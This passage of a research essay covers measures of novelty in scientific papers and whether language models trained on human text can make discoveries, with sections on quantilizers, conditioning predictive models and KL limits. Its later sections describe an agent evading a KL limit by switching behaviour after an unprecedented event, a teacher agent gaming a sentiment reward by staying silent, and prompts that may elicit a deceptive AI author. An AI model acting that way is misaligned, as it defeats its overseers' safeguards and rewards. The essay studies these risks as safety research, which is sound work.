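1. List every pair of references in a paper, and replace each reference with the journal that published it. A paper with n references has n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
2. Count how often each pair of journals occurs in the reference lists of all papers published that year.
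3. Shuffle the citations among all papers at random, but let every paper keep its number of references, its number of citations and their spread over time. Do this ten times, and find the average count and the standard deviation for each pair of journals.
4. Calculate a z-score for each pair: z = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation.

A positive z-score means that scientists cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict, while a negative one means they do so less often, which makes the combination atypical. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

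The median z-score of a paper's pairs measures how conventional the paper is overall, and the 10th percentile describes its more unusual pairs. Uzzi and his colleagues call a paper highly conventional if its median is in the upper half of all papers, and say it has "tail novelty" if its 10th percentile is below zero.

Suppose a paper from the 1990s cites four articles in chemistry journals and one in an ecology journal, which makes ten pairs. The ecology journal and one of the chemistry journals occur together 40 times that year. In the shuffled networks they occur together 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so the pair's z-score is (40 − 100)/20 = −3. In ascending order, the ten z-scores are −3, −1, 20, 60, 110, 130, 180, 240, 300 and 400. Their median is 120, and since half of all papers in the 1990s had a median above 99.5, this paper is highly conventional. The 10th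 percentile of its z-scores is negative, so it also has tail novelty.

The unusual part can be small in longer papers too. If three of a paper's 40 references come from a distant field, they form 111 of its 780 pairs with the other 37. That is 14% of the pairs, enough to make the 10th percentile negative. Two such references would not be quite enough, because they would form just under 10% of the pairs.

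### Conventional papers with an unusual part

Uzzi and colleagues applied this method to 17.9 million papers from all fields. They defined a hit as a paper in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication, so the average hit rate is 5 per 100. The table shows their results for 1990–2000. Its last column is each group's hit rate multiplied by its size.

| Type of paper | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers | Share of all hits |
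|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional, with tail novelty | 6.7% | 9.11 | 12% |
| Highly conventional, no tail novelty | 44% | 5.82 | 51% |
| Less conventional, with tail novelty | 26% | 5.33 | 28% |
| Less conventional, no tail novelty | 23% | 2.05 | 9% |

Highly conventional papers that also contained some unusual combinations of prior work were nearly twice as likely as the average paper to become hits. But they were also the smallest group and supplied only about one hit in eight. About 60% of hits had no such unusual combinations, so a system that never combined distant sources could still write most kinds of highly cited paper. A hit here is a paper in the top 5% by citations, which is a low bar, but the pattern was similar for the top 1%.

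Conventionality mattered about as much as novelty. Among papers with tail novelty, the more conventional half had 1.7 times the hit rate of the less conventional half. The hit rate peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality. Uzzi and his colleagues compare this with *On the Origin of Species*, which Darwin began with the familiar subject of breeding dogs, cattle and birds.

Tail novelty appeared in 49.7% of papers by teams of three or more, compared with 36.1% of papers by single authors, and the teams' papers were otherwise just as conventional. One explanation is that a team knows more than one person does. Larger teams also get more citations at nearly any mix of novelty and convention, but team size does not explain the link between tail novelty and higher impact, which held for single authors, pairs and larger teams.

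### Differences between fields

Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Atypical combinations are confounded by disciplinary effects*, repeated the analysis with 12 million newer papers from a different database and a simpler way of calculating expected counts. The hit rates were very similar to the original ones: 9.6 per 100 for conventional papers with an unusual part and 2.1 for papers with neither quality. When they counted the top 5% within each discipline as hits, instead of the top 5% across all of science, the same groups ranked highest and lowest, but the gap between them shrank considerably. Part of the original effect therefore came from fields such as biochemistry, where papers get many citations and tend to mix typical and atypical sources.

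Boyack and Klavans also found that three journals, *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations. These journals publish work from every field, so an immunologist who cites an immunology paper in *Nature* can seem to be combining distant areas. The researchers also point out that conventional papers with an unusual part had the highest hit rate in only 64% of the 243 fields that the original study examined, though chance alone would put any one of four groups first in about 25% of fields.

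A more serious criticism, made in *Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019), is that the shuffling can replace a reference in quantum physics with one in entomology or classical literature. In one test, the applied physics papers of 1985 contained a single reference to genetics before shuffling and 1,496 afterwards. Physicists hardly ever cite genetics, so almost any pair of physics journals looks extremely conventional compared with the shuffled baseline.

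Bradley and colleagues then shuffled references only within applied physics, immunology or metabolism. In immunology, this changed the sign of the z-score for 29% of journal pairs. The supposedly universal pattern disappeared. In immunology and metabolism, papers published in 1995 were most likely to be in the top 1% by citations if they were conventional and lacked tail novelty, while in applied physics the most likely were unconventional papers with tail novelty. When they counted the top 10% instead, the ranking of these categories in applied physics changed from one year to another, so no simple rule replaces the original one.

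The baseline made by shuffling within immunology shows which combinations are unusual for an immunologist, while the one made by shuffling everything shows which are unusual for science as a whole. Bradley and his colleagues fit the data better, but they don't claim their baseline is realistic. A modest association between unusual combinations and impact remains, though it varies by field and may be absent in some.

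### Whether the measure captures novelty

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, counted only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They weighted each new pair by 1 minus the similarity of the two journals, which they measured by how often other papers cite each of them alongside the same third journals. A paper's novelty is the sum of these weights. One of their examples is a 2001 paper showing that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps to switch genes off. Nine of the 861 journal pairs in its references were new, which put it in the top 1% for novelty in its field. The discovery led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

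Atypicality and the count of new pairs are only weakly correlated. In *New and atypical combinations*, Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020) calculated both for physics articles, using subject codes in place of journals, and found a rank correlation of 0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Atypicality had a correlation of 0.85 with a standard measure of how interdisciplinary a paper is. The count of new pairs had a different problem, because its distribution barely changed when the researchers shuffled the references at random.

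Both measures also missed some articles that led to Nobel Prizes or that physicists regard as milestones. Fontana and colleagues point out that a reference list shows which pieces of knowledge a paper combines but not how it combines them, much as diamond and graphite are both made of carbon but differ in how the atoms are arranged. Better counting would not solve this problem, because a scientist who sees a familiar problem in a new way may cite exactly what everyone else cites. Wang and colleagues add that some breakthroughs come from a new instrument or an unexpected observation.

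Expert opinion gives atypicality some support. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) compared both measures with data from F1000Prime, where biomedical experts recommend papers and say what is notable about them. The comparison supported the measure of Uzzi and his colleagues but raised doubts about the count of new pairs. Atypicality is also still widely used. *SciSciNet*, an open database for research on science, lists atypicality scores for about 44 million publications, and *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026) defines a novel paper as one whose 10th-percentile z-score is below zero.

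### Delayed recognition

Novel work takes longer to attract citations, so a study's result depends on how many years of citations it counts. Wang and colleagues followed 661,643 papers from 2001 for fifteen years. Only 11% had any new pair of journals in their references, and the researchers classed the most novel 1% in each field as highly novel. After fifteen years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field than papers with no new pairs. They had no such advantage during the first three years, and at first they were less likely to be top-cited. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage.

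Nearly all of the eventual citation advantage of highly novel papers came from other fields. These papers had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited by researchers in other fields, but no significant advantage within their own. They also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of journals publishing comparable papers.

Highly novel papers also had a higher risk of failure. Their odds of ending up in the least-cited tenth, rather than the middle 80%, were 15% higher than those of papers with no new pairs. Their 57% advantage in reaching the top 1% is small in absolute terms, raising the chance from about 1% to about 1.6%.

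A wide spread of outcomes suits a system that generates many candidates and keeps the best, provided that its score can identify them. Delayed recognition makes the best work harder to identify. A score trained on citations in the first two years, or on journal prestige, would rank some of the most novel work too low. Expert reviewers may not correct this error. Wang and his co-authors cite a field experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators systematically gave lower marks to highly novel research proposals.

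### Outsiders and inventors

In *Surprising Combinations of Research Contents and Contexts*, Feng Shi and James Evans (2023) trained a model on tens of millions of papers and patents to predict which keywords and which cited journals would occur together. The less probable a paper's combination was under the model, the more likely the paper was to be among the 10% most cited. Surprising papers came more often from scientists in one field who published a solution for readers in a distant field than from people with broad backgrounds or teams of mixed specialists. The physicist Leo Szilard, who moved into biology, is a well-known example.

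Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani found a similar outsider advantage in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010). They studied 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve and posted on the website InnoCentive with a cash prize. Solvers were more likely to win if the problem was further from their own field. But people choose which problems to attempt, and outsiders probably attempt one only if they already have a promising idea.

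In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues found that, across millions of papers and patents, impact fell steeply as researchers and inventors moved further from their earlier work. This is compatible with Shi and Evans if outsiders usually fail for lack of expertise but occasionally succeed with something insiders would not have tried. It also suggests that newcomers are held back mainly by not knowing the new field, which would be less of a problem for a model trained on the literature of both fields.

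Patents show a similar mix of high risk and occasional high reward. Lee Fleming's 2001 study, as described by Wang and colleagues, found that inventions combining technologies in unfamiliar ways received fewer citations on average, but that their citation counts varied more. Hyejin Youn and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, examined American patents from 1790 to 2010 using the patent office's technology codes. New codes had become rare, so inventors mostly worked with existing technologies, but roughly 60% of patents still contained a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used. In a later study, Youn, Daniel Kim and others compared the frequency of code pairs with the frequency expected by chance, as Uzzi and his colleagues had done with journals. Patents that added something unusual to a conventional base again had the most citations.

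### Rare combinations in a model of human text

A model that imitated scientists perfectly would produce unusual combinations as often as they do. About one paper in nine would cite a new pair of journals together, and one in fifteen would belong to the group with the highest hit rate. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 could select only papers from that group, and it could increase hidden harm by at most a factor of 20.

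Finding a particular valuable combination is much harder. The 15,613 journals in the original study form about 122 million pairs, and most of the unused pairs are presumably unused for good reason. Others are unused only because nobody has read both literatures. Human text contains few examples of either kind, so a model that learns how often scientists make a connection will give both a low probability, even if it has enough information to distinguish them.

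In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson found a neglected connection between two sets of medical papers. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow in the cold, reported that patients had thick blood and platelets that clumped together. Papers on nutrition reported that fish oil reduced both problems. The two sets of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later found some benefit.

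A model trained on the medical literature of the time would have given the statement "fish oil relieves Raynaud's syndrome" a very low probability, because nobody had written it. It could still have reached the idea through ordinary steps. Suppose one in ten of its discussions of the syndrome mention thick blood, one in ten of those go on to consider what thins blood, and one in twenty of those name fish oil. The idea then appears once in 2,000 attempts. A combination that is extremely rare in human writing can therefore be only moderately rare in the output of a model that reasons at length, which greatly reduces how much selection a quantilizer needs.

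The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in 2023 why language models had not made discoveries by combining the facts they had memorised. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much would notice that two separate facts about a symptom pointed to a cure. AI systems have since made discoveries, but an experiment by Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans suggests part of the reason earlier models had not. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), they trained models on invented facts, such as who a person's spouse was and where the spouse was born. If the two facts came from separate documents, the models could combine them to say where the person's spouse was born only if they first wrote down the spouse's name.

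Something must also prompt the model to consider the two facts together. Swanson was looking for unconnected literatures, whereas a language model mostly responds to users' questions. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen proposed a system that runs continuously in the background, looks for connections between random pairs of concepts, and keeps any that a second model rates as interesting. This would take a lot of compute, since even 10,000 concepts form about 50 million pairs.

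### Models steered away from the crowd

Jamshid Sourati and James Evans (2023), in *Accelerating Science with Human-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished combinations that scientists neglect from those that look scientifically unpromising. They used papers to build a network linking researchers to the materials and properties they study. A material and a property may be close together in this network because the same people work on both, or because a few people know the specialists in each. Adding this information about authors improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400% over models that used only the content of the research. This suggests that much of what scientists discover next depends on who is in a position to notice it.

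Sourati and Evans then reversed the preference, searching for "alien" hypotheses that were plausible from the content of the literature but far from any group of experts. As they moved the model's predictions further from experts, scientists became much less likely to publish the predicted discoveries, but the hypotheses' merit, as estimated from physical theory and simulations, fell much less. These estimates are not experimental results, and later publications are a poor test of ideas chosen because scientists were unlikely to pursue them.

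Steering, like conditioning, weakens a quantilizer's guarantee because the base distribution no longer matches what humans would do. The risk is smaller if the system only suggests hypotheses and people decide which to test, because proposing a strange idea does less harm than taking a strange action.

### How unusual AI-generated ideas are

Most tests of AI-generated research ideas have relied on human judgment instead of journal pairs. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 79 specialists in language processing review ideas without knowing whether another researcher or a model had written them. The model's ideas averaged 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8, although the model often repeated itself and Si, Yang and Hashimoto had to filter its output.

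The model's lead disappeared when people carried out the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers randomly assigned ideas to 43 specialists, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. Reviewers then rated the finished projects. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for human ideas on every criterion, including novelty. An idea can apparently seem original partly because its description leaves out the details that would show its weaknesses.

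Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for earlier sources behind 50 AI-generated research proposals. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Reviewers who are not searching for a source can easily miss one, especially one outside their speciality.

Reference lists offer a check that depends less on reviewers. Andres Algaba and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to suggest references for 10,000 papers. The suggestions matched the papers' subjects about as well as the real references did, but they favoured highly cited work. A model with this bias would tend to miss little-known papers like those that Swanson connected, even if they were in its training data. The study tested one older model without telling it to search more widely, so the result describes a default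 tendency that a different prompt might change.

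## Whether a model of human writing imitates the average, the mixture or the best

A language model well fitted by next-word training infers from the context what kind of person is writing and continues accordingly, rather than averaging all the authors in its training data. The quality of its output therefore depends partly on what the prompt indicates about the author. Few of the authors in the training data are outstanding scientists, but this does not make the model write like a typical author whatever the prompt.

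### How next-word training combines authors

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be part of a word). Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. This penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If several authors could have written the text so far, the best prediction is a mixture:

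P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(author i | text so far) × P(next word | author i, text so far)

Suppose half the authors in the data estimate some quantity at 10 and the other half at 20. A system that minimises squared error would answer 15, which nobody wrote. A language model gives 10 and 20 a probability of one half each, unless the context favours one group.

The weights follow Bayes' rule. Each author's weight is proportional to her share of the texts in the data times the probability that she would have written the text so far. If an author wrote one text in a million, but is twice as likely as anyone else to write each word of a passage, twenty words multiply the odds in her favour by 2²⁰, or about a million. She is then about as likely to be the author as everyone else combined. After thirty words, the odds are about 1,000 to one in her favour.

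An author's rarity is therefore a small obstacle if the context identifies her, but style identifies an author much more easily than ability does. A user can write an opening in Einstein's style, but to show Einstein's ability on an unsolved problem, the opening would have to contain a promising start on that problem, which the user does not have.

Real models contain no list of authors and only approximate this ideal, but there is some evidence that they infer who wrote a text. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on written records of chess games, and its internal representations reflected the players' identities as well as who was winning.

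### Three imitators of physicists

An average and a mixture differ most in the tail. The table below applies the Q model to three hypothetical imitators, using the values Sinatra and colleagues fitted to their physicists. The averaging imitator writes every paper as a physicist of median Q would. The mixture imitator picks a new author for each paper, choosing prolific authors more often because they supply more of the text. The imitator conditioned on excellence writes only as a physicist with a Q of 10, a level about one in 700 physicists reach.

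| Imitator | Papers with more than 200 citations |
|---|---|
| Averaging | 1 in 5,700 |
| Mixture | 1 in 1,200 |
| Conditioned on excellence | 1 in 64 |

The mixture does nearly five times as well as the average because it includes the few physicists who write a large share of the top papers. Conditioning on excellence would raise the rate by almost another factor of 20. A quantilizer could then select far less strictly, but with a weaker guarantee.

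### Asking for a breakthrough

The simplest way to condition a model on excellence is to ask for it in the prompt. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests describing the writer as a good and extremely capable person who wants to accomplish the task, and he expects this to produce performance at the top of the human range.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) show in *Conditioning Predictive Models* why this may not work. They treat a prompt as an observation. The model continues with the text that would most plausibly follow the prompt if someone had found it in the world. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it began by explaining that no single solution exists. This was a sensible prediction, since a real document with that title would almost certainly not have contained a full solution.

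The model changed its approach when Hubinger and colleagues labelled the document a technical report from ARC, an organisation that does alignment research. It wrote an introduction that announced a full solution to the problem but contained only generalities. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a prompt can specify only what an observer would see, not what is true. They had obtained a prediction of an article that claims to solve the problem, and could not tell whether the article was the model's best attempt at a solution.

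Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose one text in a million reports a genuine breakthrough, and one in ten thousand falsely claims to. If every genuine breakthrough is announced as one, a million texts include 101 claims, of which one is genuine:

P(genuine | claim) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) = 1/101 ≈ 1%

A model that predicted such texts perfectly would follow a claim of a breakthrough with a false one 99% of the time.

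Even so, conditioning has raised the rate of genuine breakthroughs from one in a million to one in 101, so a quantilizer could in principle use a q of about 0.01 instead of 0.000001. But its score would have to distinguish the genuine breakthrough from a hundred texts written to sound like breakthroughs, which is much harder than distinguishing it from ordinary writing.

More detail in the prompt can help, because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is genuine. The claim alone gives odds of one to 100. Adding a detail that is ten times as common in genuine cases as in false ones raises the odds to one to ten, a probability of about 9%, and a second such detail makes them even. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding technical analysis by other experts, news reports from reliable sources and signed endorsements. They also suggest training models on text labelled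 with its date and web address, so that a prompt could specify a trustworthy source.

This evidence loses value if people who make false claims imitate it. The user also has to invent it, and a sufficiently unlikely set of documents has possible explanations other than a breakthrough, such as fiction, an April Fools' joke or a prompt that someone wrote to extract an answer from a language model.

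### Demanding more than people would write

Jermyn's warning about deceptive agents applies more strongly as selection gets stricter, because a human source becomes less likely. Mild selection might produce the work of an extremely capable biologist who could well be alive today. Stricter selection might produce her work on the best day of her life, the work of a biologist more capable than any who is ever likely to exist, or the work of an AI pretending to be a biologist.

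Hubinger and colleagues explain the change with an example from chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by two exceptional humans. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. A prompt that demands exceptional work can likewise lead a model to predict what an AI would write.

Suppose a model estimates that people have a one-in-a-million chance of solving some problem this year, that there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a very advanced AI secretly exists, and that such an AI would have a one-in-ten chance of publishing a solution. The AI explanation then has a probability of one in 100,000, ten times that of the human one. Given a text containing the solution, the model would assign a 91% probability to an AI having written it. The predicted AI need not be malicious, but if it is, even a rough imitation of its writing could be harmful.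 The model doesn't have to be superintelligent for this to happen.

Extra evidence in the prompt does not solve this problem, because an AI capable of deception could have faked all of it. Hubinger and colleagues consider describing a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, such as one where a nuclear war has destroyed the chip industry. Another option is to divide a project into short pieces, each of which a person could plausibly have written. But if the user feeds the results back into the model, the prompt describes years of research that appeared overnight, which is even less plausible than the original request.

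Their argument is theoretical except for one anecdote. GPT-3.5 ended an essay on the future of AI by stating that an AI writer had written it. They note that its later training may have made it more likely to identify itself as an AI, so the example does not establish that a demanding prompt has this effect.

Einstein was human, so a human-like prior does not rule out work of his quality. But a user who asks for such work wants a discovery today, on a problem the user chose. That is far less likely than someone, somewhere, making a discovery of that quality within a century.

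### Conditioning on good results

An engineer might try to avoid these problems by labelling the training data with a measure of success. A commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that this would be easy for a game such as Breakout, where the data include scores and one could ask for play from the top 5%. Text on the internet has only implicit labels, such as a remark that the research won a Nobel Prize.

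Researchers have tested the idea in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a system on records of past behaviour without letting it try anything new. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues trained a model to predict a player's actions from the total reward that followed. When they set a high total reward as the target, the model matched or beat the leading methods of the time on several benchmarks.

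The approach fails when high returns come from luck, as Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba explain in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). Suppose people can either take 10 points for certain or accept a 1% chance of 100 points. Everyone who scored 100 took the gamble, so a system asked for 100 will gamble too and average one point instead of ten.

David Brandfonbrener and colleagues found in *When Does Return-Conditioned Supervised Learning Work for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) that the method needs an environment with almost no randomness. It also needs complete examples of success, whereas some other methods can combine the good parts of several failed attempts.

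Scientific success involves a lot of randomness, and there are few complete examples of great success. In the Q model, a physics paper with 200 citations typically has an author whose Q is about twice the median, but the paper's luck is about 16 times the median. A system that imitates such authors can reproduce their advantage in Q but not their luck, so most of its papers will be much less successful than those its designers selected.

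### Chess players who outvote their mistakes

An imitator can outperform everyone it imitates, and the chess experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows one way. They trained small models on games from the website Lichess, about a billion in all, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training games included only players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for a second and 1500 for a third. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board, and a model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

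The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model samples each move with the probability it has learned, while near zero it almost always plays the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the model limited to 1500 did not improve on its players.

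Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary in their simplified setting, where every player contributes equally to every position. A model that samples from the mixture then has an expected score equal to the average of the players' scores:

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k ≤ the largest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ

This is a formal version of the view that an imitator cannot exceed its best demonstrator.

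Low temperature removes this limit by turning the mixture into a majority vote. Suppose players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that samples from this mixture also plays the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most common move plays the best one every time, because no single mistake is as common.

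Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Low temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, as estimated by the chess engine Stockfish. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that they do not all blunder in the same place.

A vote cannot correct mistakes that most players share. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not just a noisy version of one rated 2000. In support, they found less variety in the moves of the group with the higher rating limit.

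The same vote would eliminate most great discoveries. If one player in a million sees a brilliant sacrifice and 30% prefer an ordinary move, a model at low temperature will play the ordinary move. Low temperature cancels independent errors, but it also discards rare correct ideas and cannot supply an idea that nobody had. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond human experts.

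### Experts who know different things

A follow-up study looked at other ways for a model to surpass its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three:

- **Skill denoising** cancels independent errors, as in the chess experiment.
- **Skill selection** draws on different experts for different subjects.
- **Skill generalization** combines knowledge from several experts to answer questions that none of them could answer alone.

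They tested each with simulated experts who wrote about a network of invented people, places and facts. For denoising, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero.

Selection can work even without a low temperature. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of medical questions correctly and 10% of legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse. On an equal number of medical and legal questions, each gets half right. If the two write equally often about both subjects, a model that samples from the mixture of their writing also gets half right. But if the doctor writes 90% of the medical text and the lawyer 90% of the legal text, the model gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% right. The limit that Zhang and colleagues proved does not apply, because the experts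 no longer contribute equally to every question.

This requires that people write more about subjects they understand. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that the difference in their accuracy, multiplied by the difference in how much each writes on the question, must be positive on average. In their experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. The condition is plausible for established science but doubtful for claims of a revolution in physics, where the people who write the most are often not those who know the most.

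Generalization was much harder. The model had to combine a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another, without writing out the intermediate step. It was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rephrasing the facts in several ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. The study classifies the last improvement as a form of selection, because the model then answers two separate questions, each of which an expert in the data could answer.

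Combining known facts can yield a discovery, as it did in Swanson's work on fish oil. But Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", and in all three of their mechanisms the necessary facts are already in the data. A new concept such as curved space-time would need more than these mechanisms provide.

### Predictor or imitator

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text can require more than human ability. His example is a web page that lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model would have to factor the product to predict them, which is far harder.

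Ordinary text contains similar problems. An author may have spent days on a paragraph that a model has to predict one word at a time, with limited computation for each. People make errors without trying, but predicting exactly which error someone will make requires understanding both the subject and her misunderstanding of it. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which perhaps no human could have predicted.

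The last example matters most for discovery. A results section records what happened in an experiment, so a model that predicted it well would contain knowledge about nature that the researchers had to run the experiment to learn. A user could draw on this knowledge by describing an experiment and asking for the results, without asking the model to imitate a superhuman author.

Yudkowsky's argument is about what training rewards, and critics replied that this is little guide to what training achieves. In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter saw no reason to think that models of any realistic size could predict so well. Others disputed that predicting text is harder than being human, since human brains also predict their surroundings and could always do it better. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the claim that imitation cannot make a system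 more capable than the people it imitates. He also acknowledges in the post that GPT models will not learn to factor large numbers.

Another commenter relied on an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each word has a 0.1% chance of taking the text off course, a 5,000-word text has less than a 1% chance of staying on course. The argument assumes that the model can't notice and correct its mistakes the way people do, and newer systems that check and revise their work have weakened it.

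A model could know more than any human and still complete an average paper in an average way, because that would be the best prediction. The ability of the demonstrators therefore roughly limits what a faithful imitator writes when nothing in the context calls for more, but it doesn't limit what the model can learn. The essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous Janus, similarly argues that what a model can learn from a data set depends on the regularities in all of it, not on its most capable contributor.

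A later review of Yudkowsky's post called the question "academic in 2024", because developers had begun training models on much more than human text. The question still matters in practice for quantilizers, whose guarantee requires a base distribution that matches what people do.

### When staying close to an imitator is not enough

Developers often limit how far later training can move a language model from its original predictions. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the average natural logarithm of how many times more probable the trained model makes its own outputs than the original model did. A quantilizer that keeps the top one in 22,000 outputs has a KL divergence of 10 nats, and one that keeps the top one in a million has about 14.

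Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that such limits can fail even if the people in the data are entirely trustworthy, because an ideal imitator has to allow for different behavior in situations absent from its data. If the data fit the hypothesis that people behave in a certain way, they fit equally well the hypothesis that people behave this way until some unprecedented event and then pursue a particular goal by any means. If the second hypothesis takes only 20 more bits to describe, the imitator has to give it at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the weight of the first.

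A system optimizing for that goal can exploit this small probability by waiting for the event and then switching to behaviour that no human would choose. The switch uses up about 14 nats of the limit, but continuing the new behaviour uses almost none, because the imitator now predicts that it will continue. More training data hardly helps, since it rules out strange behaviour only in situations that have already occurred. In this example, a limit loose enough to allow one-in-a-million discoveries is also loose enough to allow the switch.

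Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and limited its KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring system counted as neutral and therefore better than a complaint. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. In comparisons judged by a second language model, the original model's teacher won 85% of the time against the 10-nat agent and 89% against the 20-nat agent.

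Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would have such a silent teacher. The agent could therefore stay close to the model of human behaviour while moving much further from human behaviour itself. The experiment shows that an agent can adopt a strange and simple pattern without moving far from an imitative model. It does not confirm the whole theory, which concerns an idealised imitator that nobody could build, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe.

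The remedy they propose comes from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which describes an imitator that considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator for help. In a toy simulation of a travel agency, it asked about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

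This caution would make great discoveries even rarer. The imitator never takes an action on its own initiative if any plausible model predicts that the demonstrator would not take it, and few models of a working scientist would confidently predict that she is about to found a new field.

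## Knowledge and reasoning that scientists do not write down

Even a model that could write exactly like an outstanding scientist would have learned from her papers, which contain only part of what she knows and does. She has skills that she could not put into words. She also knows things that she could write down but doesn't, because they seem obvious, she wants to keep them to herself, or she hasn't noticed that they matter. Her papers also leave out most of the search that led to their results, including failed attempts.

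### Skills that resist description

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), using cycling as one of his examples. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given lean, the curvature of her turn must be inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so at half the speed she must turn four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and it would not help a beginner, who can't do the calculation while falling.

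In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge by why it stays unspoken. People could state relational tacit knowledge but don't, out of secrecy or because they misjudge what the listener needs. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on the body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part. According to Taber's review of the book, Collins thinks individuals live off this shared knowledge like parasites, and that it lets humans do things that depend on interpreting a social context, which machines cannot do.

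Language models have weakened that last claim. In an early paper, Collins used the example of the letter x in algebra. Without being told, students learn that x means the same in chalk as in print but can mean different things in different equations, and no list of past uses would tell them how to use it in future. But language models have learned to use x correctly from examples. So a rule that nobody can state is no great obstacle if the text contains enough examples of people following it. Laboratory skills are harder to learn from text because the relevant examples are movements, sights and sounds that nobody recorded.

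### The laser that nobody built from papers

That early paper, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), followed the spread of a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The device was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He later also interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

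Several people he spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but none had got one to work. Each successful laboratory had learned from another that already had the laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

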